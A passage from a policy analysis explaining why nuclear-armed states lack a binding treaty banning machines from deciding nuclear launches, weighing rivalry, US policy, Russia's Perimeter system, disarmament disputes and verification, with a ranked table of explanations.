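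Military AI could strengthen this motive. Researchers at SIPRI warn that a state might adopt a policy of launching on warning, before the attacker's missiles land, to preserve its deterrent. The state would then have less time for human judgment and more reason to automate.

Medvedev's remark is weak evidence of Russian policy. He called the dead hand "non-existent" in the same message, and Meduza's *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric* (2025) reports that the spokesman said soon afterwards that Putin's position was the definitive one. Perimeter also reportedly relies on a crew to launch the missiles, so negotiators could write a ban that allowed it. Most importantly, this explanation applies mainly to Russia and perhaps North Korea, and the other nuclear-armed states could have proposed a treaty among themselves.

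### Rivalry and the lack of a forum

In November 2025, the United States blamed China and Russia for failing to engage in meaningful arms control, telling the First Committee that the obstacle to disarmament was not "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements", according to UN Transcripts. The joint Western statement on AI also accused one unnamed nuclear-weapon state of an "opaque build-up" and another of dangerous nuclear rhetoric. New START expired in February 2026, ending the last binding limits on the two largest arsenals.

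Relations between the two largest nuclear powers were better when governments agreed on the two older treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, about six weeks before the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements to limit strategic weapons. The laser protocol came four years after the Soviet Union collapsed. In both periods, the two powers were already cooperating on more important subjects. That cooperation is the clearest difference from the present, and the main reason to think rivalry explains more of the delay than problems with verification or definitions do.

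In 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that statement needed only the two leaders and their staff. A treaty is harder to reach because officials have to settle every word, legislators may have to approve it, and each leader has to defend a legally binding agreement with an adversary.

The lack of a forum is a weaker explanation for the delay, because states could discuss nuclear command in the P5 process, the General Assembly or the new US-China dialogue on AI. However, the subject falls outside several of the most active processes. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons concern conventional weapons, and two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, deal only with non-military uses.

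### The dispute over disarmament

The UN resolution demands human control "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which made it easy for nuclear-armed governments to treat it as another disarmament text. France, the United Kingdom and the United States addressed the resolution in one short paragraph of a statement that also rejected the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The committee was deeply divided that year, adopting only 14 of its 63 texts without a vote. Delegations requested 160 votes on proposals or parts of them, according to the United Nations. The United States asked sponsors to bring their nuclear resolutions back only every two or three years, to avoid repeating the same arguments every year.

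The disarmament language was probably not the decisive obstacle to binding limits. The three Western powers had endorsed the Seoul Blueprint in 2024, which referred to "a world free of nuclear weapons". The dispute over disarmament helps explain the UN vote, but the nuclear-armed states could negotiate their own treaty without mentioning it, and talks among only those states have not produced a binding limit either.

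### US policy on AI rules

The United States voted for UN resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons in 2024 but against their successors in 2025. Bruun and colleagues list the new administration, geopolitical tensions and objections to the text among the likely causes of the changed vote on autonomous weapons. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States did not attend the first UN-sponsored meeting on military AI, held in Geneva in June 2026.

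At the Geneva meeting, Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measures, a position that American policy does not explain. Five months later, a UN committee approved Russia's own resolution on AI governance, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. The vote was 79 to 57, with the United States and the European Union objecting, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that the text excludes military uses. Russia therefore accepts a UN role in governing AI but resists binding rules for its armed forces.

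The Biden administration sought political statements on human control rather than a treaty, so the lack of binding limits predates Trump's return to office. The current policy mainly deprives a treaty of its most useful sponsor, the United States. American support was important to the earlier bans on biological weapons and blinding lasers. President Nixon gave up biological weapons before the 1972 treaty, and the Pentagon adopted its own policy against blinding lasers weeks before governments agreed on the protocol banning them.

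### The case against a binding limit

Critics argue that a binding limit could make nuclear war more likely if it kept useful software out of service. ORF's analysts, for example, think AI could perhaps prevent an accidental launch. A treaty could also become outdated, and amending it would require the agreement of rivals who might benefit from the old wording. ORF's analysts argue that the spread of AI on the battlefield means India "cannot afford doctrinal rigidity".

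These are good arguments against banning all AI in nuclear command, but they do not apply to a ban on letting machines decide to launch, because that ban would still allow AI tools for warning and planning.

Another concern is that some governments would comply while others cheated. The Biological Weapons Convention is a clear example, since the United States destroyed its stockpile while the Soviet Union built a larger program. A country with a free press and an active legislature would also find it harder to hide a violation. As with verification, the problem is much greater for limits on AI advice than for a ban on machines that can launch nuclear weapons.

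A few writers have argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own, which a treaty would prohibit. In 2019 the American defense specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed considering an AI system with responses that leaders had chosen in advance, because faster and stealthier weapons were reducing the time a president has to decide. But such a system could turn a false warning into a nuclear war before anyone found the error, and American submarines can already retaliate after an attack.

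The most persuasive argument against a narrow treaty is that its drawbacks might outweigh its benefits. Russia could demand limits on missile defense in return for its signature, and negotiators would have less time to work on false alarms or crisis communications. Leaders might then claim to have solved the problem while AI gained influence over the advice they received. Supporters such as Kimball can reply that a pledge is much easier to drop than a treaty. Their argument is stronger if negotiators keep the treaty short and ask for nothing else in return.

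### Which explanations matter most

The table ranks the explanations by how well they account for the lack of a binding ban on launch decisions by machines. The ranking is a matter of judgment, and several of the causes reinforce each other.

| Explanation | How much it explains | Could it change quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rivalry and the lack of a forum | Most, because of the rivalry | Partly. Leaders can agree on a statement at one summit, but trust takes longer |
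| 2. Little to gain from a treaty | A great deal | Yes, after a serious false alarm |
| 3. US policy on AI rules | A fair amount since 2025 | Yes, if the president changes course |
| 4. Automated retaliation | A fair amount for Russia, perhaps also for North Korea | Probably not |
| 5. The dispute over disarmament | Much of the UN vote, but little else | Yes, if talks move to a smaller group |
| 6. Secrecy | Some | Slowly |
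| 7. Verification | Little | Slowly, through joint tests |
| 8. Definitions | Little | Yes, once governments agree on what to ban |

Secrecy and the difficulty of verification would become two of the main obstacles to limits on AI used for warning and advice. Better relations between nuclear-armed states would help, but would not make the software easier to inspect.

US policy could change fastest, because a president can send a delegation or propose talks without waiting for Congress. A change in US policy would not be enough if Russia still opposed binding measures, though China and the United States could begin without Russia. Governments could also suddenly come to expect more from a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages passed between their leaders. A false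 alarm caused by AI could create similar pressure for an agreement if the government responsible admitted what had happened.
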